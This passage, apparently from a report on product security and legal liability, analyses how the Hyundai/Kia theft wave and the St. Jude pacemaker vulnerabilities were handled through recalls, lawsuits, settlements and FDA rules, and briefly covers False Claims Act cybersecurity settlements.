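Recalls may be rare because carmakers now fix flaws before NHTSA needs to step in. Tesla, Kia and Subaru all did so, and much faster than Fiat Chrysler had. But in all three cases, researchers found the flaw, reported it privately and could later publish an account of a successful fix. Flaws that a company ignored, or that criminals found first, are less likely to appear in a list of such cases, so these three cannot establish how the industry usually behaves.

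The other explanation is that NHTSA seldom acts. Its annual report lists only 560 of the 9,821 vehicle recalls from 2015 to 2025, or 6%, as influenced by the agency, with yearly totals ranging from 18 in 2022 to 102 in 2025. But those 560 recalls covered 39% of the recalled vehicles. The agency seems to save its effort for big cases, which would include a flaw in millions of connected cars. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, accuses NHTSA of a "hands-off approach", citing a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Its complaint is mainly about how the agency supervises recalls once they have begun, so it explains less about why so few security recalls begin.

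NHTSA may also be unaware of some flaws. Carmakers share security information through Auto-ISAC, which had 64 member organizations by early 2022, but NHTSA is not a member and does not see what they share. A manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. That deadline does not apply if the manufacturer decides that a vulnerability is not a safety defect, as Fiat Chrysler maintained even while recalling the Jeeps.

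The Kia and Subaru cases do not require either explanation. Neither flaw gave access to the brakes or steering, so NHTSA would have had a weak case for a recall even if the companies had been slow to respond. The lack of a recall in the Tesla case is harder to excuse. Tesla's quick update made a recall less urgent, but an over-the-air repair can itself be a recall. According to NHTSA, Tesla's over-the-air recalls covered about 5.1 million vehicles in 2024. A recall in 2016 would have put the flaw on the public record and required Tesla to report how many cars had received the update.

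Early repair therefore better explains the lack of urgency, and NHTSA's restraint better explains the lack of any formal record. The strongest evidence that NHTSA was not purely passive is still how quickly it asked for the Jeep recall after receiving the researchers' report.

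## The Hyundai and Kia thefts: a security flaw with real victims

The Jeep owners lost partly because no criminal had ever used the flaw in their cars, but thieves did use the flaw in Hyundais and Kias. The two South Korean carmakers, part of the same group, sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilizers, electronic devices that stop an engine from starting without the right coded key. From 2021, thieves who had seen on social media how to steal these cars took many thousands of them.

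The missing immobilizer was a vulnerability even though nobody hacked the cars over a network, and the instructions for exploiting it spread online much as hacking tools do. The case is the largest test so far of whether a carmaker must pay for weak security, because owners, cities, insurers and state attorneys general all made claims.

### Why the American models had no immobilizers

An immobilizer keeps a car's engine from starting unless its computer receives an electronic code from the key. This defeats hot-wiring, in which a thief bypasses the ignition switch. *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), a Ninth Circuit order in the cities' case, summarizes their allegation that immobilizers had become standard among the world's carmakers by the 1990s. Hyundai and Kia fitted them to some of their more expensive American models but left them out of 25 others.

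The table gives the share of models sold in the United States with an immobilizer as standard. The 2011 and 2022 figures come from *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The 2015 figures come from *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (Huang, 2025), a study for the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that analyzes insurers' data.

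| Model year | Hyundai and Kia | Other brands |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17% | 92% |
| 2015 | 26% | 96% |
| 2022 | 84% | 96% |

By 2023, every Hyundai and Kia model had one.

Canada has required immobilizers on new passenger vehicles since September 2007. The same Hyundai and Kia models had them in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 114, sets a minimum level of theft protection but lets carmakers choose how to meet it, so an immobilizer is sufficient but not required.

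The Canadian comparison is good evidence that a market-access rule works, since the makers and models were the same and only the rule differed. But it overstates how much most of the industry needed the rule, because other brands fitted immobilizers to nearly all their American models without a legal requirement. The rule mattered for Hyundai and Kia, which would otherwise have left the part out.

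The Canadian cars were also useful for a product liability case. The risk-utility test calls for a safer design, and the plaintiffs could point to the same car on sale across the border.

### How the thefts spread

In late 2020, a group of teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos of how to steal the cars. A thief broke a window, pulled off the plastic cover under the steering column and turned the exposed ignition switch with a USB connector. This often took less than a minute.

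HLDI measures theft in claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year). Before 2020, the rate for Hyundais and Kias was close to the national average, which has stayed below three. Huang found that the rate for the cars that most needed a fix later exceeded 37 in some months.

Many of the thieves were joyriders, and other people got hurt. The Jeep case had involved no such physical injuries or lost property. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) reports that thefts of the two brands in Minneapolis and Saint Paul rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022. Officials linked the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis alone to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 vehicle accidents.

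### Why there was no recall

In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update. After the driver locks an updated car with the key fob, the engine will not start without a key in the ignition. About 20% of the affected cars could not take the update, often because they had no factory alarm. For those cars, the companies offered a metal protector for the ignition cylinder, the part that thieves were breaking open. They also gave some cities steering wheel locks to hand out.

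This was a service campaign. Seventeen states urged a recall, as Insurance Journal reported, but NHTSA replied in June 2023 that it had not found a safety defect or a violation of federal standards that would require one.

The agency faced two obstacles. Standard 114 does not require an immobilizer, so a car without one can comply, and Kia maintained that its cars did. The weakness was also harder to call a safety defect than the Jeeps' had been. An attacker could have disabled a Jeep's brakes while the owner was driving, whereas a hot-wired Kia became dangerous because of how the thief drove it.

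Neither point is conclusive. The stolen cars did kill people, and a recall does not require the victims to be the owners. The states later alleged that the cars did breach federal standards because thieves could bypass the ignition locks so easily. The companies settled before any court ruled on that. Without a recall, they did not have to file quarterly reports like those for the Jeep, so the best public figures on the update come from HLDI.

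### The owners' settlement

Owners were the first group to reach a settlement. Hagens Berman, which became one of their lead counsel, filed suit in August 2022, according to the firm's case page, *Hyundai / Kia Car Theft Defect* (2022). By then the thefts had been rising for more than a year. In December 2022 a panel of federal judges sent 16 lawsuits to one judge in California, James Selna, who would handle the main claims of owners, cities and insurers.

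The companies settled with the owners in 2023. Reports of the settlement give two amounts, $200 million and $145 million. According to Insurance Journal, $200 million is the estimated value of the whole agreement, which includes cash payments to drivers of up to $145 million in total.

The settlement covers more than nine million vehicles, so even the full $145 million comes to about $16 a vehicle. Most owners never had a theft, and the money was mainly for those who did. The lawyers agreed to seek about 4.9% of the settlement in fees, far below the usual 25% to 40%, according to Columbia Gorge News.

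Selna gave the settlement preliminary approval in October 2023 and entered final judgment a year later. Two objectors appealed, arguing that the total was too low or that the agreement shortchanged owners whose cars had not been stolen (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*). The Ninth Circuit rejected both appeals on January 8, 2026. One objector then petitioned the Supreme Court, which returned the petition in October 2026 because of errors in its form and gave him 60 days to correct it.

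The Hyundai and Kia owners reached a settlement agreement in about a year, while the Jeep owners spent seven years in court and got nothing. Unlike the Jeep owners, they could show real thefts and repair bills. The California Attorney General also says that resale values "plummeted", which is the kind of market evidence Judge Yandle had looked for in the Jeep case. Because the companies settled so early, no court decided whether a car without an immobilizer has a design defect.

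### The cities and the problem of the thief

Seventeen cities and towns in seven states sued to recover the cost of police work, emergency responses and property damage from the thefts. They filed a joint complaint in July 2023, although some had already sued separately. They relied mainly on negligence and on public nuisance, a claim against someone who interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. They did not bring product liability claims, because they were not users of the cars.

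Their difficulty was that thieves had directly caused the harm. Hyundai and Kia's *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint* called the thieves' acts "unforeseeable superseding causes", meaning later events so independent of the companies' conduct that the companies are not liable for the harm. The motion also argued that a company has no duty to protect others from criminals unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The landlord in the 1970 case had such a relationship with his tenant, but a carmaker has none with a city.

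Selna rejected these arguments in November 2023. He reasoned that a carmaker can foresee that the protection it builds into a car will determine how much theft other people face. Much as in the Hand formula, he weighed the burden of installing reasonable protection against the cities' costs, and he considered it "relatively slight" by comparison. The companies had warned of unlimited liability, but Selna answered that the claim concerned one specific decision by carmakers and the thefts that followed.

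The companies appealed on the question of duty. At the hearing in April 2025, Hyundai's lawyers accused the cities of inventing "a duty to the world" (Eslinger, 2025, *'There Is No Duty To The World,' Hyundai Tells 9th Circ*). That argument was awkward in Wisconsin's case, because the state's supreme court had used almost the same words to describe a duty that everyone there owes.

In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), decided in June, the Ninth Circuit allowed the Wisconsin and Ohio claims to continue. The majority reasoned that the companies had a duty to design and sell cars with reasonable care, even though they had no duty to control criminals. A company breaches the duty of reasonable care when it makes the car, before any thief is involved. For the Ohio claims, the judges relied on a case in which the state's supreme court had let Cincinnati sue gun manufacturers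 over how they designed and distributed their weapons.

New York law was less clear. In 2001 the state's highest court had refused to hold gun makers liable to the relatives of people killed with handguns, partly because there were so many potential plaintiffs and the chain from factory to shooter was so long. The Ninth Circuit noted that the guns had worked as intended, while the cities alleged a flaw in the cars themselves. It also noted that the gun ruling had followed a trial at which the plaintiffs failed to connect their injuries to the gun makers' conduct. The judges asked the New York court to decide whether the carmakers owed the cities a duty of care.

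That court agreed in September 2025 to answer the question. In February 2026, a coalition of business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief urging the court not to base a duty on foreseeability alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as settled on April 3, 2026, and the court never answered the question.

Two other defenses might have defeated the cities even if the companies owed them a duty. Judge Bridget Bade, who dissented, accepted one of them, that federal law overrode the negligence claims. Under Supreme Court precedent, if a federal safety standard deliberately gives manufacturers a choice of methods, a state court cannot hold them liable for failing to use a particular one. Bade read Standard 114 that way because regulators had said since 1968 that they wanted to allow new kinds of anti-theft device. The cities replied that an equivalent device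 would have been enough, but she found only four brief mentions of equivalents in their 543-paragraph complaint. Selna had rejected this defense, and the majority chose not to consider it. If Bade is right, a flexible federal standard can protect a company that chose the weakest option.

The remaining defense came from state law. Eight days before the appeals ruling, Selna held that Ohio's product liability statute barred the negligence claims of five Ohio cities (Patti, 2025, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*). The appeal concerned only the duty of care, so the Ninth Circuit's decision did not affect this defense.

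In the summer of 2025, Selna held five of the cities in contempt for refusing to hand over information the companies had requested, which the cities considered too burdensome to produce. Settlements followed in 2026. Brooks (2026), in *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention*, reported that Kansas City said in September it would put its share into an existing violence prevention fund. The city did not disclose the amount.

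The cities got further than most plaintiffs do when a criminal directly caused the harm. But the rulings came early and took the cities' allegations as true, and no jury considered whether the companies had been careless.

### The insurers' billion-dollar claim

Insurers paid for most of the stolen and damaged cars that had theft coverage. Several hundred of them sued to get the money back through subrogation, claiming losses of more than $1 billion. Hyundai and Kia objected that insurers collect premiums for taking on the risk of theft. Selna allowed the claims in November 2023, accepting that the thefts could be a "predictable consequence" of leaving out anti-theft protection. He wrote that if the allegations were true, nearly all of the fault lay with the carmakers.

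Insurers avoid several obstacles that stop other plaintiffs. A driver who paid a $500 deductible has little reason to hire a lawyer, but an insurer can combine thousands of losses into one claim and has records of each. A stolen or smashed car is also a real loss, which gives insurers standing.

The insurers wanted to sue the parent companies in Korea as well as the American subsidiaries. Selna dismissed the parents in July 2024 for lack of personal jurisdiction (a court's power over a particular defendant). In November 2025, the insurers' lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that the parents had decided to create a version of the cars only for the American market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Demand Inclusion of Kia, Hyundai Parents in Theft Suits* (2025).

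On September 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed that dismissal. The Korean parent companies had argued that the cars became their subsidiaries' property when they were shipped from Korea. But shipping records listed the parents as shippers, and more than 70% of Hyundai's American shipments and about 77% of Kia's went through California ports. According to *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026), the judges also took into account the decision to omit immobilizers from American cars while fitting them in Canada. They sent one part of the jurisdiction test back to Selna.

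The ruling only concerns where the parent companies can be sued, not whether either was at fault or owes the insurers anything. The insurers' claim is the largest known sum in the case, and nobody has announced a settlement.

### The states' settlement and a second repair

Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, announced an investigation in March 2023, one month after the software update came out. The states came to believe that thieves could easily get around the update. Fortune (2025) reported that Ellison appeared at the news conference on the eventual settlement with a man whose car had been stolen nine times, seven of them after he got the update.

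In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled with 35 states and the District of Columbia, according to Kelley Drye's *AGs Settle Two Car Manufacturer Multistates at the End of 2025*. The companies did not admit liability, but they agreed to pay up to $4.5 million to drivers with recent theft losses and another $4.5 million toward the cost of the investigation. They also agreed to offer the zinc-reinforced ignition protector free for every affected car, including those that already had the software.

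The repair matters much more than the payments. Hyundai and Kia estimated that fitting the protector to all eligible cars could cost over $500 million, more than 50 times the cash in the settlement. Each owner has only a year after receiving a notice to get the repair, and the total will be lower if some don't. The companies expected to offer the repair until early 2027.

The settlement also requires Hyundai and Kia to put an immobilizer in every future car they sell in the United States. They had been doing so in all their models since 2023, so this term makes their existing practice mandatory.

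These figures allow a rough use of the Hand formula. The second repair may cost $500 million, and the insurers alone claim $1 billion in losses. If the companies had fitted protectors at the start of the thefts and prevented half of the insurers' losses, the savings would have covered the cost of the repair, even without counting injuries, police time or the losses of uninsured owners. But the companies had no financial reason to count those losses unless they expected to pay for them. Owners can collect at most $149.5 million from the two settlements, about 15% of what the insurers claim. If the insurers win, the companies will have a much stronger financial reason to prevent such losses.

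### What the software update did to theft

Huang's study is the best measure of whether the update worked. Hyundai and Kia gave HLDI the identification numbers of eligible cars from model years 2011 to 2022, with the date of each upgrade. Huang compared insurance claims in 2023 and 2024 for upgraded and non-upgraded cars, counting each car as non-upgraded until it received the software.

The comparison adjusts for other things that affect theft, including the model and its age, the state, how many vehicles there are per square mile, the driver's age and marital status, and the month. Huang used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events, which estimates the natural logarithm of the claim rate:

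log(claim rate) = other factors + *b* × upgrade

Here "upgrade" is 1 for a car with the software and 0 for a car without it. The coefficient *b* is the difference in logarithms, so the upgraded car's rate equals the other car's rate multiplied by *e* to the power *b*. For Hyundai, *b* was −0.6175:

*e*^(−0.6175) ≈ 0.54, and 0.54 − 1 = −0.46, or −46%

Hyundai and Kia cars with the software had a theft claim rate 46% lower than similar cars without it. Because the sample is large, the margin of error runs only from 45% to 47%. If similar cars without the software had 20 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, upgraded ones would have about 11. The reduction for Kia alone was 45%.

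The first edition of the study, by Huang (2024) under the same title, covered 2023 alone and found larger effects:

| Claims for upgraded cars, compared with non-upgraded cars | 2023 only | 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | 53% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Thefts of the whole vehicle | 64% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Vandalism claims | 61% more | 50% more |

The increase in vandalism is probably a side effect of the update. A thief who doesn't notice the warning sticker still breaks the window and the steering column before finding that the car won't start. The owner keeps the car but has to pay for repairs, which usually cost less than replacing it.

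The narrow margin of error accounts for chance but not for differences between owners who upgraded and those who didn't. Owners who chose to upgrade may also have used a wheel lock or parked in a garage, which would make the software look more effective than it is. It could also look less effective than it is if owners on high-theft streets were the most eager to upgrade. Minnesota and the District of Columbia, both with high theft rates, had the highest upgrade rates for Hyundai. The regression adjusts for the state but not for the street or the owner's habits.

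By December 2024, 41% of eligible Hyundais and 40% of eligible Kias in HLDI's data had the update. Some of the cars without it may no longer have been on the road, and the companies had already reported a rate of about 60% in July. Both rates are far below the Jeep recall's 98%, though Jeep owners could install their patch at home.

The update alone cannot explain most of the fall in thefts. Theft claims for eligible Hyundais fell by 71% from their peak in mid-2023 to December 2024. If 41% of the cars had the software and each became 46% less likely to have a theft claim, claims would fall by only about 19% overall. Even if 60% had it, claims would fall by only 28%.

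Thefts of cars without the update fell too, especially in late 2024, but the data do not separate the possible causes. Thieves may have given up on both brands because they kept finding cars that would not start, in which case the update helped owners who never installed it. They may also have lost interest as the trend got old. Car theft was also falling nationally, from a record 1,020,729 vehicles in 2023 to about 659,880 in 2025, according to National Insurance Crime Bureau figures in News 12's *AAA* (2026), though Hyundais and Kias account for part of that drop.

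### What came before each change

The companies took three main steps to secure their American cars, and the dates suggest a different cause for each:

| Step by Hyundai and Kia | Date | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making immobilizers standard | Mostly between model years 2015 and 2022, complete by 2023 | Nearly all rival models had them, and Canada required them |
| Offering the software update | February 2023 | Thefts had been rising for two years, and owners had sued |
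| Offering the ignition protector for all affected cars | December 2025 | States had been investigating for nearly three years, and thieves were bypassing the software |

Lawsuits over the thefts cannot explain most of the spread of immobilizers, which began about five years before the videos and had reached 84% of models by model year 2022. Carmakers decide on a car's equipment well before it goes on sale, so the last models to get immobilizers probably got them because of the thefts or an existing plan, rather than the suit that Hagens Berman filed in August 2022. The spread of push-button ignition, which relies on an electronic key, may also have contributed.

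Hyundai and Kia already faced the general threat of liability in 2011, but they did not install the immobilizers that most rivals were using. One reason may be that theft claims for their cars were still near the national average, so a company estimating its future legal bills would have expected leaving out immobilizers to add little to them. The risk of harm rose abruptly once the theft method spread on social media, when millions of the cars were already on the road.

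The lawsuits are a more plausible cause of the software update, which came six months after the owners' suit and two months after the federal panel combined the cases. But the companies also faced angry customers, bad publicity and insurers wary of covering their cars. Any of these could have been enough, and the companies have not published the documents that would show what prompted the update. The cities' joint complaint and the states' investigation both came after the update, so neither can have prompted it.

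Legal pressure had its clearest effect on the ignition protector. The companies already had the part and were giving it to owners whose cars could not take the software update. For the other 80% or so, they relied on the update alone for almost three years. They offered those owners the protector only in a settlement with states that had been pressing them to do more. The states were enforcing consumer protection law, so the wider offer did not come from a product liability suit.

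## Pacemakers and other medical devices: from recall to approval rule

American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually steps in only after something goes wrong. Pacemakers and other high-risk medical devices, by contrast, need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold. But until 2023 no statute made security an explicit condition of approval, and the FDA mostly dealt with vulnerabilities after outsiders found them in devices that patients were already using. The best-known example is the recall of about 465,000 pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical.

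### A report from a short seller

On August 25, 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on St. Jude's implanted pacemakers and defibrillators, based on research by the security company MedSec. The implants communicate by radio with Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends readings to the patient's doctor. According to Courthouse News, MedSec had found at least three ways to take full control of the transmitter and two ways to attack an implant. One attack on the implant would drain its battery over a few weeks, and the other, a "crash attack", would make it malfunction.

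Muddy Waters, a short seller, had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. Miller and Valasek had given Fiat Chrysler months to prepare a patch, but Muddy Waters stood to gain if the news came as a shock. Fortune (2017) reported that Muddy Waters thought the disclosure could stop St. Jude's pending $25 billion sale to Abbott Laboratories, but Abbott completed the purchase in January 2017. According to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, the shares were down 5% at the end of the first day and 3% two weeks later. Even 3% of $25 billion is $750 million, more than the Jeep owners ever claimed from Fiat Chrysler.

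St. Jude denied the allegations. On September 7 it sued Muddy Waters and MedSec, accusing them of spreading false information to manipulate its stock (MPR News, *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations*, 2016). University of Michigan researchers who repeated the experiments gave the company some support. According to MD+DI's *St. Jude Sues Over Cybersecurity Accusations*, they found that the error messages offered as proof of a crash attack were ordinary alerts, which appear when the device is not properly plugged in.

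Government advisories later confirmed other parts of the research. In January 2017, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, reported that St. Jude had validated a flaw MedSec found that let an attacker intercept the transmitter's communications. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes flaws in the pacemakers too. One let an attacker bypass the check on who was sending commands. Another let an attacker wake the pacemaker repeatedly until its battery ran down, much like the battery attack in the Muddy Waters report. An attacker would have needed to be highly skilled and within radio range to exploit either flaw.

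Abbott settled with Muddy Waters shortly before April 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, so the case did not establish which of the disputed claims were true.

### What St. Jude had known since 2014

FDA investigators inspected the company's plant in Sylmar, California, in February 2017. FDA's warning letter of April 12, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), gives their findings. Outside assessors hired by St. Jude had concluded in a security assessment dated April 2, 2014, that several risks were not adequately controlled. The company's own risk ratings were still acceptable because it had not accurately incorporated the assessors' findings.

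The assessors had also warned that a single unlock code, built into the software, worked on all the high-voltage devices, which include defibrillators. St. Jude considered the code a safety feature because it let any doctor communicate with the implant in an emergency, but the company never assessed the risk that an attacker could learn the code and use it. St. Jude also tested that the transmitter's network ports opened for authorized connections, but not that they stayed closed to everyone else. This was roughly the same mistake as in the Jeep's radio.

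St. Jude therefore had a private warning more than two years before Muddy Waters published its report, just as Fiat Chrysler had one 18 months before the *Wired* article. St. Jude moved much faster after the report. It began a pilot release of new transmitter software on December 7, 2016, and released it fully on January 9, 2017, the day the FDA published its safety notice. The FDA advised patients to keep using the transmitters because the health benefits outweighed the security risk.

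The FDA objected to how St. Jude had made this repair. The company released the software before it had approved its own formal request for corrective action, which it approved on February 7, the day the inspection began. It had not fully investigated the cause or confirmed that the fix worked without harming the device. A company hurrying to answer bad publicity can easily skip such steps, and a faulty patch to a heart device could be as dangerous as the original flaw.

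In the warning letter, the FDA threatened the company with product seizures, court orders and fines. It also said it would not approve related high-risk devices until the company had corrected the violations. Withholding approval works like the market-access rule in the invented example, though the FDA threatened it only after the flaws were public. The letter also covered a battery fault linked to at least one death, so security was only part of what the company had to fix. The FDA closed the matter three years later (*Abbott MARCS-CMS 519686*, 2020).

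It is less certain that the letter led to the August 2017 pacemaker update. Abbott described that update as part of a planned series that began with the transmitters in January, before the inspection. But an FDA official said the agency had felt strongly that the company should offer a fix. Publication probably started the repairs, and the FDA made sure they continued and met its standards.

### A patch that many patients did not get

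The transmitters downloaded their new software at home, but Abbott could not update the implanted pacemakers remotely. The FDA approved an update to the pacemakers' firmware, the software built into a device's hardware, on August 23, 2017 (CenterWatch, *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*). Abbott announced the recall five days later, and nobody had to have a pacemaker removed. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) lists six affected models.

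At a clinic, a doctor or technician held a wand over the implant for about three minutes while it received the new software. The pacemaker ran in a backup mode during that time, at a fixed 67 beats per minute. A letter to doctors, Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), gave the malfunction rates from earlier firmware updates. Applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, they would mean:

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected number of patients |
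|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | 749 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

These problems would be manageable for most patients, but a complete loss of function is an emergency for someone whose heart depends on the pacemaker. Abbott suggested updating these patients' pacemakers at a facility where doctors could provide temporary pacing and replace the device.

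Some hospitals decided the patch was riskier than the flaw. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, the head of cardiology at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell said his department was not recommending the patch. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital put a patient's chance of being hacked at "one-in-a-billion". A cardiologist in Louisville discussed the update only with patients who asked. By October 2017, the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none involving serious harm, and there were no known hacks.

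If Zweibel's figure was right, the update was not worth the risk, about one in 33,000, that it would disable the pacemaker. But his figure was a guess, and rare attacks can become common, as thefts of Hyundais and Kias did after a method spread online. Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, called the vulnerabilities an "unacceptable" risk and warned doctors not to assume that hacking was too unlikely to matter. The agency could not require patients to get the update.

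Most patients apparently did not get the update. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received it at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. A 2022 press release from the publisher Elsevier, *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks*, put the figure at under 25% for certain Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators more than four years after the recall began. The two figures may come from the same data. Both are far below the Jeep recall's 98%, and also below the roughly 40% of eligible Hyundais and Kias that had the anti-theft software.

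The low figure partly reflects reasonable medical advice, so it is a poor measure of Abbott's effort. Pacemakers made from August 28, 2017, came with the new firmware, and older ones eventually need replacing. In April 2018 Abbott extended the update to 11 families of defibrillators (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). Those patients had another reason to accept it, because the same update warned of sudden battery failure. The Elsevier release describes a woman whose defibrillator gave her unnecessary shocks without any hacker being involved, probably because it lacked the recommended security update.

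### Why patients had little chance in court

Clinton Ross, who had a St. Jude defibrillator, sued the company in California the day after the Muddy Waters report, alleging breach of warranty, fraudulent concealment and negligence. His doctor had advised him to stop using the transmitter, so he had to go back to routine checks in person. That is a more concrete loss than the Jeep owners had. But the case ended in dismissal on December 28, 2016, according to Top Class Actions, which does not give the reason. The FDA published its first notice about the flaws 12 days after the dismissal.

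If the suit had continued, Ross would have faced an obstacle that car owners mostly avoid. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks, or "preempts", many product liability claims under state law. MedCity News reported that a judge relied on federal law to dismiss a class action over recalled Guidant pacemakers. Preemption is settled law for approved medical devices, but Judge Bade's related argument in the Hyundai and Kia case was made in dissent.

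Preemption also defeated a suit by an Alaska health benefits trust, which claimed that St. Jude should have disclosed its battery fault sooner. According to Law360's *Abbott Labs, St. Jude Avoid Suit Over Battery Defects Again* (2019), the judge accepted that the delay had cost the trust money but dismissed its claims, because state law cannot require more disclosure than the FDA does. If a suit over a known and dangerous defect can fail on these grounds, a suit over a vulnerability that nobody has exploited is even less likely to succeed. Makers of approved devices therefore have less to fear from product liability than carmakers do, and the security of their devices depends more on the FDA.

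### Security as a condition of approval

The FDA had already issued guidance on security, including *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), but its recommendations were not binding. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the federal law on drugs and devices, which took effect on March 29, 2023. The section covers "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker could exploit.

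A company applying to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a way for researchers to report them. It must have processes to keep the device secure and must provide updates, on a regular schedule for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk and as soon as possible for critical ones. The application must also list the device's software components, including those written by other companies, in a software bill of materials.

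Earlier cases show why Congress wanted these things settled in advance. In 2019, Medtronic had to recall 11 insulin pump models because an attacker could have used a flaw in them to give a patient too much or too little insulin, and no update could fix it. The FDA told patients to replace the pumps. The component list, which NHTSA also recommends to carmakers, would have helped in 2021, when the FDA told manufacturers to check their products for the Log4j flaw.

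If an application lacks the required material, the FDA can refuse to accept it for review, and the company cannot sell the device until it supplies what is missing. The agency said it would generally not refuse applications on these grounds alone until October 2023, to give companies time to prepare. It can also turn down a complete application if the security evidence is too weak. Companies must meet the statute's requirements, but they may do so in ways other than those described in the current guidance on what to submit, FDA (2026), which is nonbinding.

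Section 524B would probably have changed how St. Jude handled its 2014 assessment. At the time, the company could rate its own risks as acceptable, and the FDA found the discrepancy only when it inspected the plant three years later. Applicants must now give the FDA their security evidence before the first sale. A company could still leave out an unfavorable finding, but reviewers would be looking for it.

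### Whether devices have improved since 2023

The FDA's public alerts offer a rough comparison. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, counted 18 between June 2013 and January 2025:

| Period | FDA security alerts |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 to 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 to January 2025 | 1 |

The notable increase in alerts that Menon describes lasted only until 2022. The list on the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page still ended with the January 2025 alert, even though the page included news from June 2026. That makes one alert in more than three years under section 524B, compared with 15 in the six years before it.

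The drop was too large and came too early to credit to the new law. Section 524B applies to new applications, so in 2023 nearly every device in a hospital had reached the market without having to meet it. The number of alerts also depends on which flaws the FDA decides deserve one. Five of the 18 alerts concerned software that many manufacturers shared, such as Log4j, and the number of such alerts depends on what researchers happen to discover. None of the 18 involved a known injury from an attack, so counting injuries would not reveal an improvement either.

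A better test would compare devices approved before and after March 2023. *Cybersecurity features of digital medical devices* (Stern, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) examined how often the FDA's public product summaries mentioned software and cybersecurity. Repeating the analysis on recent summaries would show whether companies now document security more often. To find out whether the devices are harder to hack, researchers would have to test them or count the serious vulnerabilities found in each group at the same age.

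### When the government is the injured customer

On July 31, 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over the security of its machines, although the case involved no injured patient. The government relied on the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly charge it for something they have not delivered. Alston & Bird lists NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department among the buyers of the machines.

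The Department of Justice alleged in *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that Illumina sold sequencers with vulnerable software from 2016 to 2023, did not give its security staff enough support, and falsely claimed to meet recognized security standards. The settlement did not establish that these allegations were true.

In such a case, the government is the injured party because it paid for a secure machine and allegedly received an insecure one, whether or not anyone hacked it. The Jeep owners similarly argued that they had overpaid, but they had to prove their own loss to have standing. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, brought this case and received $1.9 million. As an insider, she could know what the company had promised and what its engineers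 had done, evidence that ordinary buyers rarely see before discovery.

Cisco had made a similar settlement in 2019, paying $8.6 million to end a whistleblower's claim that it had sold federal and state agencies video surveillance software with known security flaws. Inside Privacy describes the Illumina case as the latest in a series of cybersecurity settlements under the Act, and Skadden warned device makers in *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) that they now face this risk on top of FDA enforcement. St. Jude also paid under the Act, though not over hacking. The allegations in the Department of Justice's *St. Jude Agrees to Pay $27 Million for Allegedly Selling Defective Heart Devices* (2021) concern sales between November 2014 and October 2016, the month St. Jude recalled defibrillators with faulty batteries.

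The Act applies only to claims involving public money, so a private laboratory with the same Illumina machine would need a different legal claim. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no changes to the sequencers. The FDA had warned laboratories about a vulnerability in the sequencers' software in June 2022, three years before the settlement, so any repair of that flaw probably resulted more from the warning than from the payment.

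## Cameras and routers: enforcement orders and the botnets

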